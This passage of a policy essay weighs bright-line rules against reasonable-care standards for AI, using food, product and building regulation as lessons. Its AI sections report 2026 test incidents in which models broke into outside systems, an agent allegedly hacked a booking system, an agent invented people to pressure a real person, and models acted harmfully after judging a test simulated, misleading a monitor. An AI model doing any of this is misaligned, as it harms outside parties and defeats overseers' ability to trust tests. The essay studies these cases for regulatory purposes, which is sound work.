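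The same arithmetic applies to searching records. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. An inspector who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic's search missed a set of relevant records, which is why the fourth incident came to light later. The company then extended the search to roughly 481 million records, most of which it could check only with automated tools.

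Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this serious. If the developer had not foreseen it, the Commerce Department would have had great difficulty persuading a judge that it was "imminent". A regulator might do better with a direct demonstration, such as an evaluator showing that a model can help a novice through the hard steps of making a weapon. But that would show only that the model has the capability. How soon someone will misuse it depends on who gets access, what safeguards they face and what they want to do.

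The break-ins also fell far below the thresholds in the federal proposals, since nobody reported a death or anything near $1 billion in damage. California's law requires developers to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED found that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, though the company said it had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. A threshold that might be reasonable for blocking a product is much too high for deciding whether developers must report a near miss.

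Lawmakers could base the rule on what a system is capable of rather than the harm it causes, for example by setting a threshold score on a test of biological weapons knowledge. This is more promising, but it depends on having such tests. Anthropic (2026) described the discipline of evaluating frontier AI as "young" when it proposed its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposals on similar grounds, pointing out that most of what they needed to work had yet to be built, including the definitions of thresholds and the institutions to assess models.

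### Behavioural red lines

Forbidden behaviour seems easier to define than future harm, but the European Union's experience suggests that defining it still takes lengthy explanation. Article 5 of the AI Act bans eight practices, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices*, published in February 2025, explains them in well over 100 pages.

The ban on inferring workers' emotions is among the clearer ones, but the guidelines still had to explain that a system infers an emotion when it concludes that an employee is happy, not when it notices that the employee is smiling. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions because they are physical states. The ban doesn't cover a system that judges a worker's mood from the words of an email, because it doesn't use biometric data, but it does cover one that judges mood from how the worker types.

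The ban on scraping faces also needed interpretation. Under the guidelines, it does not cover someone who collects faces to train a generator of imaginary people, because the purpose isn't to recognise anyone. These readings are sensible, but few people would have guessed all of them from the text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge may read the bans differently.

In Kaplow's terms, the Commission was still writing the rule after the legislature had passed it. Companies got most of the answers before any fines, so this wasn't a failure. But the work of writing a bright-line rule includes years of guidance, and passing a one-sentence prohibition takes less work than settling what it covers.

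Russell's line against breaking into other computer systems would need the same work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If it did, it crossed Russell's line, but withdrawing the product everywhere in response would be disproportionate. An exception for trivial break-ins would require somebody to decide which ones are trivial.

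A rule that allows no violations also gets stricter as testing improves. This happened to the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American ban on food additives that cause cancer, when chemists learned to detect smaller traces. Similarly, an AI model that passed in January may fail in June because someone wrote a better prompt, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

### Two laws applied to the same incidents

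Read literally, Russell's line would have removed a large part of the industry's products in a few months. Models from four leading developers broke into outside systems, and those on the market would have had to be withdrawn. Applying the line would not have required an explanation of why the models did it, which is an advantage because Anthropic's explanation changed. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September, it had concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

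The literal reading leaves it unclear what "the system" is, though. The tests ran without safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The maker has broken the rule if the law regulates the model, but perhaps nobody has if it regulates the product on sale. Some of the models were not on sale, so there was no product to withdraw.

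Ending the withdrawal would be hard too. Anthropic built a simulation of one incident and found that the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is a large improvement, but it would not let a company show that the violation won't happen again. Russell would agree with Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought OpenAI's position was indefensible for this reason and told KQED that it was "pretty nuts" to say that you don't know how to stop a model from hacking another company again.

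Under a reasonable-care standard, a court would instead ask what the companies should have done. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them and reviewing the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Telling the models which systems were off limits might also have helped. The burden of these precautions is small compared with the damage a hacking agent could do, so a court could well find that somebody was careless. It would still have to divide the blame between Anthropic and Irregular, which had misunderstood each other about internet access.

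OpenAI's case is harder because it had isolated its models, and they got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a prosecutor or claimant could plausibly argue that it was reckless to turn off safeguards on a very capable model with any link to the outside. They were writing about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which already forbids unauthorised access but makes liability depend partly on the offender's state of mind. As of August, no court had decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system. The nearest precedent is a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across a network without further instructions from him.

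| Incident | Russell's line, read literally | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | Crossed | Arguable: isolated, but with safeguards off and one link outside |
| Anthropic's tests | Crossed | Probably breached by the developer, the contractor or both |
| Meta's and Google's tests | Crossed | Depends on what each company checked before relying on the contractor |
| AI Security Institute's tests | Unclear, because pressure on a person is not a break-in | Mainly a question about the institute, which had allowed internet access |

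The last row is a difficult case for the bright-line rule. An agent that invents people to manipulate a real person is at least as alarming as one that guesses a password, but Russell's list doesn't mention it. A court applying a reasonable-care standard could consider both.

But developers got no answer from the standard in the months when they most needed one. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, so no ruling is expected from a suit by him. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to keep its documents, but that may not lead to a case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that claimants would probably have to prove negligence, which is difficult while people are still working out what good practice is. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more optimistic.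 A court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, even if it doesn't understand the software, and a judge might treat an AI break-in the same way.

The literal line has a worse defect, which is that it discourages companies from looking for problems. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, and learned of it because the company went looking. If each discovery meant the automatic loss of a product, companies would have a strong reason not to search hundreds of millions of records, and many would search less. Defenders of bright lines can answer that the same threat would have made companies seal their test environments properly. Both effects are plausible. The law could keep more of the incentive to seal test environments by punishing concealment much more heavily than an incident the company reports promptly.

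Lawmakers could also write a less ambitious rule now. It might forbid testing a frontier model's hacking ability with safeguards off unless a separate team has confirmed that there is no route to the internet and someone is watching the test live. An inspector could check both conditions. The rule would have covered the configuration mistakes and, read strictly, OpenAI's single connection. It would need an exception for tests that require the internet, such as the AI Security Institute's. Nobody was likely to write this rule in 2025, but writing it after the summer of 2026 takes little foresight. This supports Schuett and colleagues' advice to let rules follow experience, although in this case the experience came from models entering systems whose owners had not consented.

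### Tests that companies can prepare for

When a safety test is precise, companies may design their products to pass it instead of making them safe. European car makers did this with the official test for carbon dioxide emissions. For many years the test followed a fixed driving pattern in a laboratory, and makers could prepare a car for it without lowering its emissions in ordinary driving. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2017), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. It found that real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 9 percent for new cars in 2001 and by 42 percent in 2016.

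Much of the carmakers' preparation for the test was legal, and it increased as the European Union tightened its limits. The carmakers were complying with a bright-line performance standard, but compliance became a much weaker guide to emissions on the road. Regulators introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their actual fuel use. The new test narrowed the gap between official and actual emissions, but the Commission's first figures from these records, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20 percent more than their official ratings.

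An AI developer can prepare for a test too, even without intending to cheat, by training a model on similar questions. After the break-ins, Anthropic reasonably added tests for the behaviour involved, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise. But if the law required every developer to pass that exercise, a pass would soon mean less, because everyone would know what the exercise looked like.

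A language model may recognise that it is being tested without anyone programming it to. Cars did this only when a manufacturer cheated, as Volkswagen did by installing software that detected official tests and turned up the pollution controls. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in the real world, or they might wrongly say the same thing there, as the earlier models had. One automated monitor missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

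Regulators can make their tests harder to game. They can publish the forbidden behaviour and the pass mark but keep the test questions secret. They can also change the questions for each model and compare the results with what happens after release. Each of these measures makes the outcome slightly less predictable for the company. That is acceptable because the company can still prepare honestly, as a student can who knows the syllabus but not the exam questions.

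### What would settle it

Much of this disagreement is factual. A regulator could give several independent teams the same model and the same proposed line, and see how often they reach the same verdict. The records of the 2026 incidents would be a good place to start, because they contain the hard cases that a drafter would forget. If competent teams often disagreed about whether a model had crossed the line, companies could not predict the verdict either, and the law would need a better definition or an open standard.

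A regulator could also measure how long a line stays accurate by recording each year how many models below a compute threshold show a dangerous ability and how many above it don't. In the invented example, a line that stays accurate for three years would pay for itself, while one that fails within a year would need cheap updates. The most important evidence would be whether models that pass a secret test cause fewer incidents after release than models that fail it or barely pass. Collecting that evidence requires incident reporting of the kind Coglianese and Crum suggested, covering incidents that happen in testing and hurt nobody. Congress or the states could require such reports immediately, without first agreeing on what makes a model unsafe. Unauthorised access to an outside system would trigger a report, which would be due within days.

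## What food and household product safety show

Regulators of meat, food additives and household goods have safety data that AI regulators lack. American agencies and hospitals have counted contaminated samples and injured children for decades, and some of these counts cover the years before and after a fixed limit took effect or a court struck one down. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the limit, because other things changed at the same time.

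### Two bacteria in raw meat

In the winter of 1992–93, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected more than 700 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can destroy the kidneys, and four children died. In 1994 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US Department of Agriculture's meat inspection agency, responded by declaring the bacterium an "adulterant" in raw ground beef. The law forbids the sale of adulterated meat, so nobody may sell a batch raw if a laboratory finds any O157:H7 in it. At a later public meeting, FSIS officials gave two reasons for starting to test finished beef: first, to push the industry into action, and second, to keep contaminated meat out of shops. The agency has since added six related groups of *E. coli* to the ban.

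FSIS set a different kind of limit for Salmonella, which is much more common in raw meat. Under rules adopted in 1996, it tested each plant's products to check whether its required hazard plan was working. A ground beef plant failed if more than 5 of 53 samples contained Salmonella. If a plant failed three rounds in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and the plant could not legally sell meat without inspection.

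The limit of 5 in 53 allowed for some chance variation. FSIS had set the standard at 7.5 percent, the national average at the time, and 7.5 percent of 53 is about 4. If the samples are independent, a plant with exactly the average rate would pass a round about 80 percent of the time and have less than a 1 percent chance of failing three in a row. A plant with twice the average rate would pass only 17 percent of rounds and have a 56 percent chance of failing three in a row. The rule was lenient towards average plants and fairly good at catching bad ones, but catching them took months.

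Both limits were bright lines because a plant's compliance depended on a laboratory count, and both rules as written set a fixed consequence for failure. The *E. coli* rule allowed no contamination, and a company that violated it lost the batch. The Salmonella rule allowed some contamination, but a company that exceeded the limit could lose its plant.

### A precise limit without legal authority

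*Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how FSIS tried to close a plant under the Salmonella rule. Supreme Beef, a Texas company, bought beef from others and ground it. FSIS found Salmonella in 47 percent of the samples in its first round of tests, which began in November 1998. After the company made changes, the share fell to 20.8 percent in the second round. Supreme Beef objected that its own tests on matching samples had found Salmonella in only 7.5 percent.

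By October 1999 Supreme Beef was failing a third round, and FSIS prepared to withdraw its inspectors. The company sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. The trial judge allowed it to stay open, then ruled in its favour in 2000. The appeals court agreed the following year, by which time the company was bankrupt.

The court objected to the legal basis for the limit. The law let USDA act against meat prepared in "insanitary conditions" that might have "rendered" it harmful, and the judges read "rendered" to mean that the harm had to arise inside the plant. Supreme Beef said the Salmonella was already in the meat it bought, and USDA did not dispute this. FSIS had tested only the finished beef, so it could not show how much contamination the plant had added. Courts had also held that Salmonella does not make raw meat adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills it.

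An appeals court ruling took away USDA's authority to shut plants for exceeding its Salmonella limit, according to *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. FSIS kept testing plants without that authority. Farm Forward (2026), an advocacy group, says large poultry companies have repeatedly failed the current standards with "zero consequences".

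An AI company that builds its product on another developer's model could argue, as Supreme Beef did, that the danger was already in what it bought. A legislature that wants a limit to apply to the finished product would have to say so in the statute and specify which company is responsible.

### What happened to contamination and illness

The *E. coli* rule did not immediately reduce contamination. FSIS found the bacterium in 0.17 percent of ground beef samples in 1998, 0.41 percent in 1999 and 0.86 percent in 2000, according to CIDRAP's *USDA reports less E coli O157:H7 in ground beef this year* (2003). FSIS had adopted a more sensitive test in 1999, so the rise doesn't prove that contamination was increasing. The rate was still 0.78 percent in 2002. By 2004 it had fallen to 0.17 percent, or 14 of 8,010 samples, as CIDRAP's *E coli in ground beef dropped in 2004, USDA says* reported.

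Later figures in FSIS's *Unweighted E. coli O157:H7 percent positive values*, which exclude follow-up samples, are lower for the early years but show a similar fall, from 0.80 percent in 2001 to 0.17 percent in 2005. The rate was 0.44 percent in 2008 and 0.23 percent in 2010, but FSIS's *Microbiological Testing Program for Escherichia coli O157:H7* warns against comparing the 2008 results with earlier years because the agency changed how it assigned samples to dates.

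Contamination therefore began to fall eight years into the ban. In October 2002, after a very large recall and new evidence that the bacterium was common on carcasses, FSIS ordered beef plants to review their hazard plans. Plants that could not show that contamination was unlikely had to take specific steps against it. FSIS said most plants made major changes, such as installing new equipment. USDA gave this management-based regulation most of the credit for the decline. But plants had a strong reason to take the reviews seriously, since they could lose a batch or face a recall after a single positive test. Craig Hedberg, a food safety expert at the University of Minnesota, doubted that anyone would ever have the data to divide the credit precisely.

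*Vital Signs* (Gilliss, Cronquist and colleagues, 2011) used laboratory-confirmed infections from ten sites covering about 15 percent of Americans. O157 infections also fell, and were 44 percent less common in 2010 than in 1996–98 (uncertainty range 31 to 55 percent). Salmonella infections had not changed significantly. The report listed the ban and the 234 beef recalls that followed it among the likely causes of the fall in O157 infections, along with cleaner slaughter, faster outbreak detection, better restaurant rules and greater public awareness of the risks of undercooked beef.

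Salmonella also reaches people through many other foods, including eggs, so a beef or poultry rule could succeed without changing the total much. The comparison therefore does not establish that the stricter rule worked and the weaker one failed. Within the total, one common type, Typhimurium, fell by 53 percent, while another, Newport, more than doubled. For the years since, *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Louis and colleagues) found that the overall rate was stable from 2004 to 2024, but that newer diagnostic tests were picking up mild cases that doctors used to miss. Serious cases may therefore have declined even though the overall rate did not.

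Some evidence also suggests that the Salmonella standard worked while FSIS could still enforce it. *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision* (Glickman, 2000) credits the standard with helping to cut Salmonella on raw meat and poultry by up to 50 percent. Glickman was defending the standard after losing in court, and "up to" presumably describes the best result. But if he was even roughly right, a limit that tolerated some contamination could change what plants did, provided that they expected to close if they kept failing. Because the limits for both bacteria were precise, comparing them shows more about the effect of enforceable consequences than about the effect of precise or vague wording.

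### Beef for schools

A better comparison comes from plants that sold beef under two limits at once. Another branch of USDA buys ground beef for the National School Lunch Program, and since 2003 it has refused any that contains Salmonella. A laboratory tests every 10,000-pound lot. If a lot fails, the company has to sell the meat for a less valuable use or throw it away, and a supplier that fails repeatedly can lose the right to bid. The same companies may also sell beef to shops and restaurants under the ordinary limit of 5 positive samples in 53.

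*The Food Safety Performance of Ground Beef Suppliers*, a USDA report by Ollinger, Guthrie and Bovay (2014), compares test results from 2006 to 2012 for 887 plants, 54 of them approved to supply schools. The right-hand column shows how often a plant's results met a limit one-tenth of the ordinary one, which means no Salmonella in a full set of 53 samples.

| Beef tested | Samples with Salmonella | Results meeting one-tenth of the ordinary limit |
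|---|---|---|
| Sold to schools | 0.7% | 78% |
| Sold commercially by plants that bid for school contracts that year | 1.6% | 55% |
| Sold commercially by approved plants that did not bid that year | 4.1% | 20% |

Plants without approval to supply schools sold only to commercial buyers. Their beef met the stricter limit 59 percent of the time, about as often as the school suppliers' commercial beef did. The school suppliers therefore delivered cleaner beef to the customer that rejected beef contaminated with Salmonella, rather than running unusually clean plants overall.

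In *Pass or Fail*, a later journal article on the same years, Ollinger and Bovay (2018) modelled plants' decisions to register as suppliers and then to bid, along with their test results. They found that beef for schools was 21 to 22 percentage points more likely to meet a zero-tolerance standard than beef tested in ordinary inspections, and called the incentives "highly effective".

These differences have several possible causes. Plants could choose whether to bid, and some evidence suggests they bid when their recent tests had gone well. The tests also differed. FSIS usually sampled a plant's commercial beef at random, less than once a year, while the plant's own staff took the school samples and sent them to an independent laboratory. A company could also test its beef privately, send the clean lots to schools and sell the rest elsewhere, which would protect schoolchildren without making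 the country's beef any safer overall.

Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that companies respond when a buyer rejects every lot that fails a test. They did so although a National Academy of Sciences committee had criticised the school programme's standards in 2010 for lacking a scientific basis. A government could try the same approach with the AI systems it buys, without first persuading a legislature to regulate the systems everyone else buys. But developers might then sell the government a safer version than they sell the public, as the beef companies may have done.

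### Moving the line for chicken

FSIS also used publicity against poultry plants. In 2003 it suggested that it might name plants that failed their Salmonella tests, and in 2006 it introduced a simpler rating and warned that it would publish results if results didn't improve (Ollinger and Bovay, *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*). When FSIS named chicken plants with poor or mediocre results, Salmonella levels dropped substantially between 2008 and 2010, according to *Food-safety test performance and public disclosure* (Ollinger, Bovay and colleagues, 2015).

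In July 2011, FSIS tightened the limit, allowing Salmonella on only 7.5 percent of whole chickens at a plant, down from 20 percent. In a working paper, Bovay (2020) estimated that the net effect was to more than double average Salmonella rates. Plants made more effort when it could keep their names off the list and less when they already knew whether they would be on it. A plant with 15 percent contamination that could get down to 10 percent at reasonable cost would fail the new limit either way, so it would have less reason to make the improvement.

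This is one study, and its result is surprisingly large. But the mechanism is plausible and could affect any law with a single pass mark. An AI developer has little to gain from making a model slightly safer if it is far from passing, and no reason to improve a model that already passes easily. Several thresholds with rising consequences would reduce the problem, but companies would find them harder to follow.

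In August 2024, FSIS proposed to treat some Salmonella in raw poultry as it treated *E. coli* in beef. The rule would have barred the sale of raw chicken and turkey with more than 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) per gram, or with any detectable amount of the most virulent types, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. FSIS (2025) withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025, under a new administration. Super (2025), writing for the chicken industry in *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework*, reported that the agency's legal authority to set the limits was one of the most disputed issues in the public comments. FSIS said in its *Special Alert* (2025) that it would consider updating its existing performance standards.

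In 2024, FSIS decided to ban the sale of breaded, stuffed raw chicken with one or more colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram. But a fixed limit needs a reliable test. *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* (Beach, 2026) reported that the USDA now considered some previously approved tests for chicken products unsatisfactory because they gave false positives, and that Consumer Reports wanted to see the evidence. Companies have good reason to challenge a test when a false positive automatically means losing the batch.

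Meanwhile, USDA has gone back to giving plants more choice. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) described a project in which plants choose between critical control points and "biomapping", measuring bacteria at several stages of production to find where contamination rises or falls. The project may show regulators which methods work, but it does not replace the sales ban that FSIS withdrew.

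### The Delaney Clause

Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, the FDA may not approve a food additive at any dose if it causes cancer when people or animals eat it. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Scientists still have to judge whether a study shows that a substance causes cancer, but once they conclude that it does, the FDA may not weigh the substance's benefits against its risks.

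#### Saccharin

In 1977, the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian experiment in which rats developed bladder tumours on a diet containing 5 percent of the sweetener. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener widely available in the United States. Diabetics, dieters and the soft drink industry objected, and before the end of the year Congress blocked the ban with a moratorium and required a warning label instead. Congress renewed the moratorium several times.

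Researchers later traced the tumours to features of rat urine that people do not share. In 2000, the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens and Congress stopped requiring the label. The clause would have banned saccharin over a danger that did not apply to people, and the public kept the product only because Congress overrode its own rule. Legislators would face similar pressure if an automatic penalty removed an AI product that millions of people used every day, and they might give in even if the product, unlike saccharin, was dangerous.

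#### Smaller and smaller traces

The clause sets no minimum amount, so it became stricter as detection improved. In 1986, the FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks when it approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for uses such as cosmetics. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. If everyone in the United States at the time had faced a risk of one in 19 billion, about 0.01 cancers would have been expected. In 1987, a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but ruled that the clause allowed no such exception.

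The clause caused a more serious problem with pesticides. Another appeals court held in 1992 that it applied to pesticides that became concentrated in processed food, with no exception for trivial risks. Regulators weighed risks and benefits for residues on raw food, so the law treated the same chemical differently on a raw tomato than in tomato paste. The clause could also keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using an older one that was more dangerous in other ways.

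Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The new law requires a "reasonable certainty" that the residues will do no harm, and normally an extra tenfold margin of safety to protect children. This is a legal standard, but the Environmental Protection Agency applies it by setting a numerical limit for each pesticide on each food. Farmers and food companies still have a bright line, and the agency can change the number without asking Congress. Russell wanted an AI agency to have the same kind of power.

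#### Red No. 3

The FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a colouring used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, in January 2025. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The agency said the tumours arose through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and that the evidence did not show a cancer risk to people, but the Delaney Clause still required it to revoke approval. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

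The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat studies, but banned it from food only after consumer groups filed a petition in 2022. The law gave the agency no discretion about what to decide, but allowed it to delay the decision for about 35 years. In such a law, a deadline or a right for outsiders to force a decision matters as much as the wording of the ban.

The clause may also have discouraged companies from developing additives that might cause cancer, a benefit that nobody can measure. A flat ban was easier to defend in 1958, because scientists had no dependable way of estimating the risk from a small dose. AI regulators now have a similar problem estimating risk.

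### Magnets, walkers and lighters

#### Magnets

Small, powerful magnets sold in sets as desk toys became popular around 2009. If a child swallows two or more, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and tear holes in it. In 2012, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began using lawsuits and recalls to get the sets off the market, and a rule covering the whole category took effect in April 2015. Under the rule, a magnet small enough to swallow could not have a "flux index" above 50. The index is the square of the magnetic field at the surface multiplied by the area of the magnet's pole, so a laboratory can measure it from a single unit.

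A federal appeals court struck down the rule in November 2016 because the commission had not adequately explained its injury estimates or its view of how useful the magnets were. Sales resumed. A new commission rule with essentially the same limit took effect in October 2022.

American poison centres received about a third fewer magnet cases a year in 2012–17, when magnet sets were mostly off the market, than in 2008–11. In 2018–19, after the sets had returned, the annual number was more than four times as high as in 2012–17. These figures are an imperfect measure, because people choose whether to call, news coverage may prompt more calls, and the cases include other kinds of magnet. But cases fell when the sets left the market and rose when they came back, which is more convincing evidence than a single fall after a new law.

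The first fall began about three years before the rule took effect, so what mattered was removing the magnets, which the CPSC had mostly done through individual cases. The rule's advantage was that the commission would not have to bring a separate case over whether each new seller's product was defective. But since 2022 the commission has repeatedly had to warn the public about illegal magnet sets from foreign sellers on online marketplaces. Recalls also do not retrieve every magnet already in people's homes.

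#### Infant walkers

American hospital emergency departments treated about 20,650 children under 15 months for injuries involving infant walkers in 1990, and about 3,200 in 2003. Most of the injured children over the whole period had fallen down stairs. In 1997, a voluntary standard introduced a stair-fall test, in which a walker carrying a dummy moves towards the edge of a platform and has to stop before it falls. The CPSC made a stricter version of the standard mandatory in 2010, and average annual injuries were about 23 percent lower in the four years after that than in the four years before.

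Most of the decline therefore came before the mandatory standard. But manufacturers knew during the 1990s that the CPSC was considering a mandatory rule, so the decline does not show that voluntary standards are enough. Parents were also buying fewer walkers, partly because stationary play centres had become popular and paediatricians were warning against walkers. Without a count of walkers in use, nobody can tell how much safer each one became.

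Canada banned the sale, import and advertising of baby walkers in 2004, including second-hand sales. The ban went further than the American rule, under which roughly 2,000 children a year were still going to hospital. A ban prevents almost all injuries from new walkers, while a stair test does not protect a child who uses the walker to reach a hot stove. But comparing the two countries would exaggerate the effect of the Canadian law, because a voluntary industry standard had kept most new walkers out of Canadian shops since 1989. The public also lost unusually little from a ban, because walkers do not help children learn to walk.

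#### Child-resistant lighters

Since 1994, the CPSC has required disposable lighters to pass a test with children. The tester gives 100 children, aged between three and a half and four and a quarter, dummy lighters that make a sound or flash instead of a flame. The children try to operate the lighters for five minutes, watch an adult do it, and try for another five. At least 85 percent must fail, and if the first result is close, the tester adds a second panel of 100. The manufacturer can use any mechanism that passes.

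Commission researchers compared fires in 1985–87 with fires in 1997–99, using fires started by children aged five and over as a control because the standard is not meant to stop older children. Fires started by younger children fell by 58 percent more than expected from this comparison. The researchers estimated that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998. Of the studies on the three household products, this one has the best design, because a general decline in smoking or greater care by parents should have affected both age groups. Its estimates would still be too high if parents had become more careful only with their youngest children.

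A lighter passes the test if no more than 15 percent of the children can operate it, so a fixed pass mark can save lives without requiring perfection. Manufacturers could not have proved in advance that no child would ever operate a lighter, and a rule requiring this would probably have removed every lighter from the market.

### Which of these conditions AI systems meet

The fixed limits that worked best had several advantages, which AI systems share only in part.

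| Condition | In these cases | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is measurable | Bacteria in a sample, strength of a magnet | Sometimes: logs can show a break-in, but a dangerous ability has no agreed unit |
| The test is cheap and repeatable | Usually, apart from disputes over false positives | Simple tests are cheap, but results vary with the prompt and the tools |
| Outsiders can test the product | Inspectors can buy or sample it | They can question a model on sale, but need the developer's help to test it without filters |
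| The product cannot react to the test | Always | Some models recognise tests |
| Removing a failure costs the public little | A batch of beef or a set of magnets | True for some specialised products, but not for a widely used general-purpose model |
| Others count the injuries | Hospitals, poison centres and disease surveillance | Mostly not yet |

A rule for a narrow AI product would meet more of these conditions. An inspector could buy a toy with a built-in chatbot, ask it a secret set of questions about self-harm or dangerous household chemicals, and order the shop to stop selling it if it failed. The shop could still sell other toys. The inspector would test the toy with its filters in place, so there would be no argument over whether the law applied to the toy or the model inside it.

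For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent to a batch of beef is probably a single version or function. A rule requiring a developer to switch off a faulty browsing tool until it was fixed would be much closer to the *E. coli* rule than one requiring the developer to withdraw the whole model. FSIS could condemn beef every week but took almost a year to try to close Supreme Beef. Penalties of any size also have to be likely enough to matter.

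The lighter test is the most promising template for measuring how much an AI system helps people do dangerous things. Testers could give novices a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a biological weapon, let half of them use the AI system and the other half only ordinary reference sources, and compare the two groups' success rates. The law could set a maximum difference between those rates. As with the children given dummy lighters, testers would observe what people can do with the product instead of inferring it from the model's exam results.

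Such a trial would take weeks, whereas the lighter test takes ten minutes per child, and developers would want to release their next model before the trial ended. It would also miss rare successes. With 100 people and a true success rate of 15 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. That is precise enough for lighters, where the law accepts that some children will succeed, but far too coarse for a weapon that one person in 10,000 might manage to build.

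## What building codes and nursing-home inspection show

Laboratories can count Salmonella in beef, but they cannot measure whether a house will stay dry for decades or whether nurses respect a resident's dignity. Lawmakers in New Zealand and England therefore set goals for buildings and let builders choose how to meet them, and Australian lawmakers did the same for nursing homes. The two building codes failed badly. But Australian nursing-home inspectors, who applied a few broad standards, seem to have agreed with one another more often than American inspectors, who applied hundreds of precise requirements.

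### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's old building rules prescribed materials and methods. The Building Act 1991 led to a code, in force from 1 January 1993, that stated the results a building had to achieve. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to make the industry more innovative and efficient.

Over the next decade, builders put up tens of thousands of homes that let in water and rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) explains that house design changed gradually, and each change removed a different defence against damp. Mediterranean-style houses became popular, often with flat roofs, narrow eaves and "monolithic" cladding, a continuous outer skin. Builders left no drainage cavity behind the skin, so water that got in around a window could not get out. In 1995 a separate change to the timber standard allowed frames of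 untreated pine (Mosley, 2025, *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*). People made these decisions at different times and for different reasons, and few of them foresaw the combined effect. The timber standard was a technical specification, so the performance-based code was not the only source of the danger.

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), the political scientist Peter May describes how the checks failed. The Act let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings, and councils had to accept the certifiers' certificates. It did not specify any inspections during construction. A developer could build where the council was lenient or go to a certifier instead, which led to "a race to the bottom". Councils and certifiers had little guidance on judging unfamiliar cladding systems, and many certifiers were poorly trained.

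Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses built in Auckland around 2000. Private inspectors acting for the council missed badly fitted flashings, the strips that keep water out of joints. By 2024, decay had made parts of the frame unsafe. The price of a unit fell from $850,000 to about $420,000, and if every unit lost as much, the total loss was $26.2 million. The owners could not sue, because the law bars claims made ten years or more after the work.

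PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the national cost at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, for 42,000 buildings. Other estimates include $23 billion for 89,000 buildings and $33 billion for 110,000 homes. Builders, architects and councils were each liable for the full loss, but many of the builders' and architects' companies no longer existed by the time the rot caused damage. Councils therefore paid most of the cost, and the government later subsidised repairs.

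The reform may still have been worth it overall. Layton adjusted the $11.3 billion to compare costs with benefits and arrived at a net cost of about $1.4 billion, valued as of 1991. Zuccollo and Hensen report that a productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year from the new code would have offset that cost. It is uncertain whether builders achieved that gain, and cheaper houses for other people would not have helped families whose savings were in rotting homes.

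#### The wording or the enforcement?

The trade magazine Building Today published a defence of the code, arguing that no leaky building had ever complied with it. This is true almost by definition, since the code required buildings to keep water out. But it is a weak defence, because builders and inspectors needed to know whether a wall would leak before it did, and they could not tell from the code's general wording.

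May blamed the details of New Zealand's system more than performance-based regulation itself. Similar claddings had caused trouble in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. May thought a prescriptive code in New Zealand would probably not have prevented the leaks, but would very likely have led officials to catch the problem before it became a crisis. Vancouver, for instance, suspended use of the method until the code was updated.

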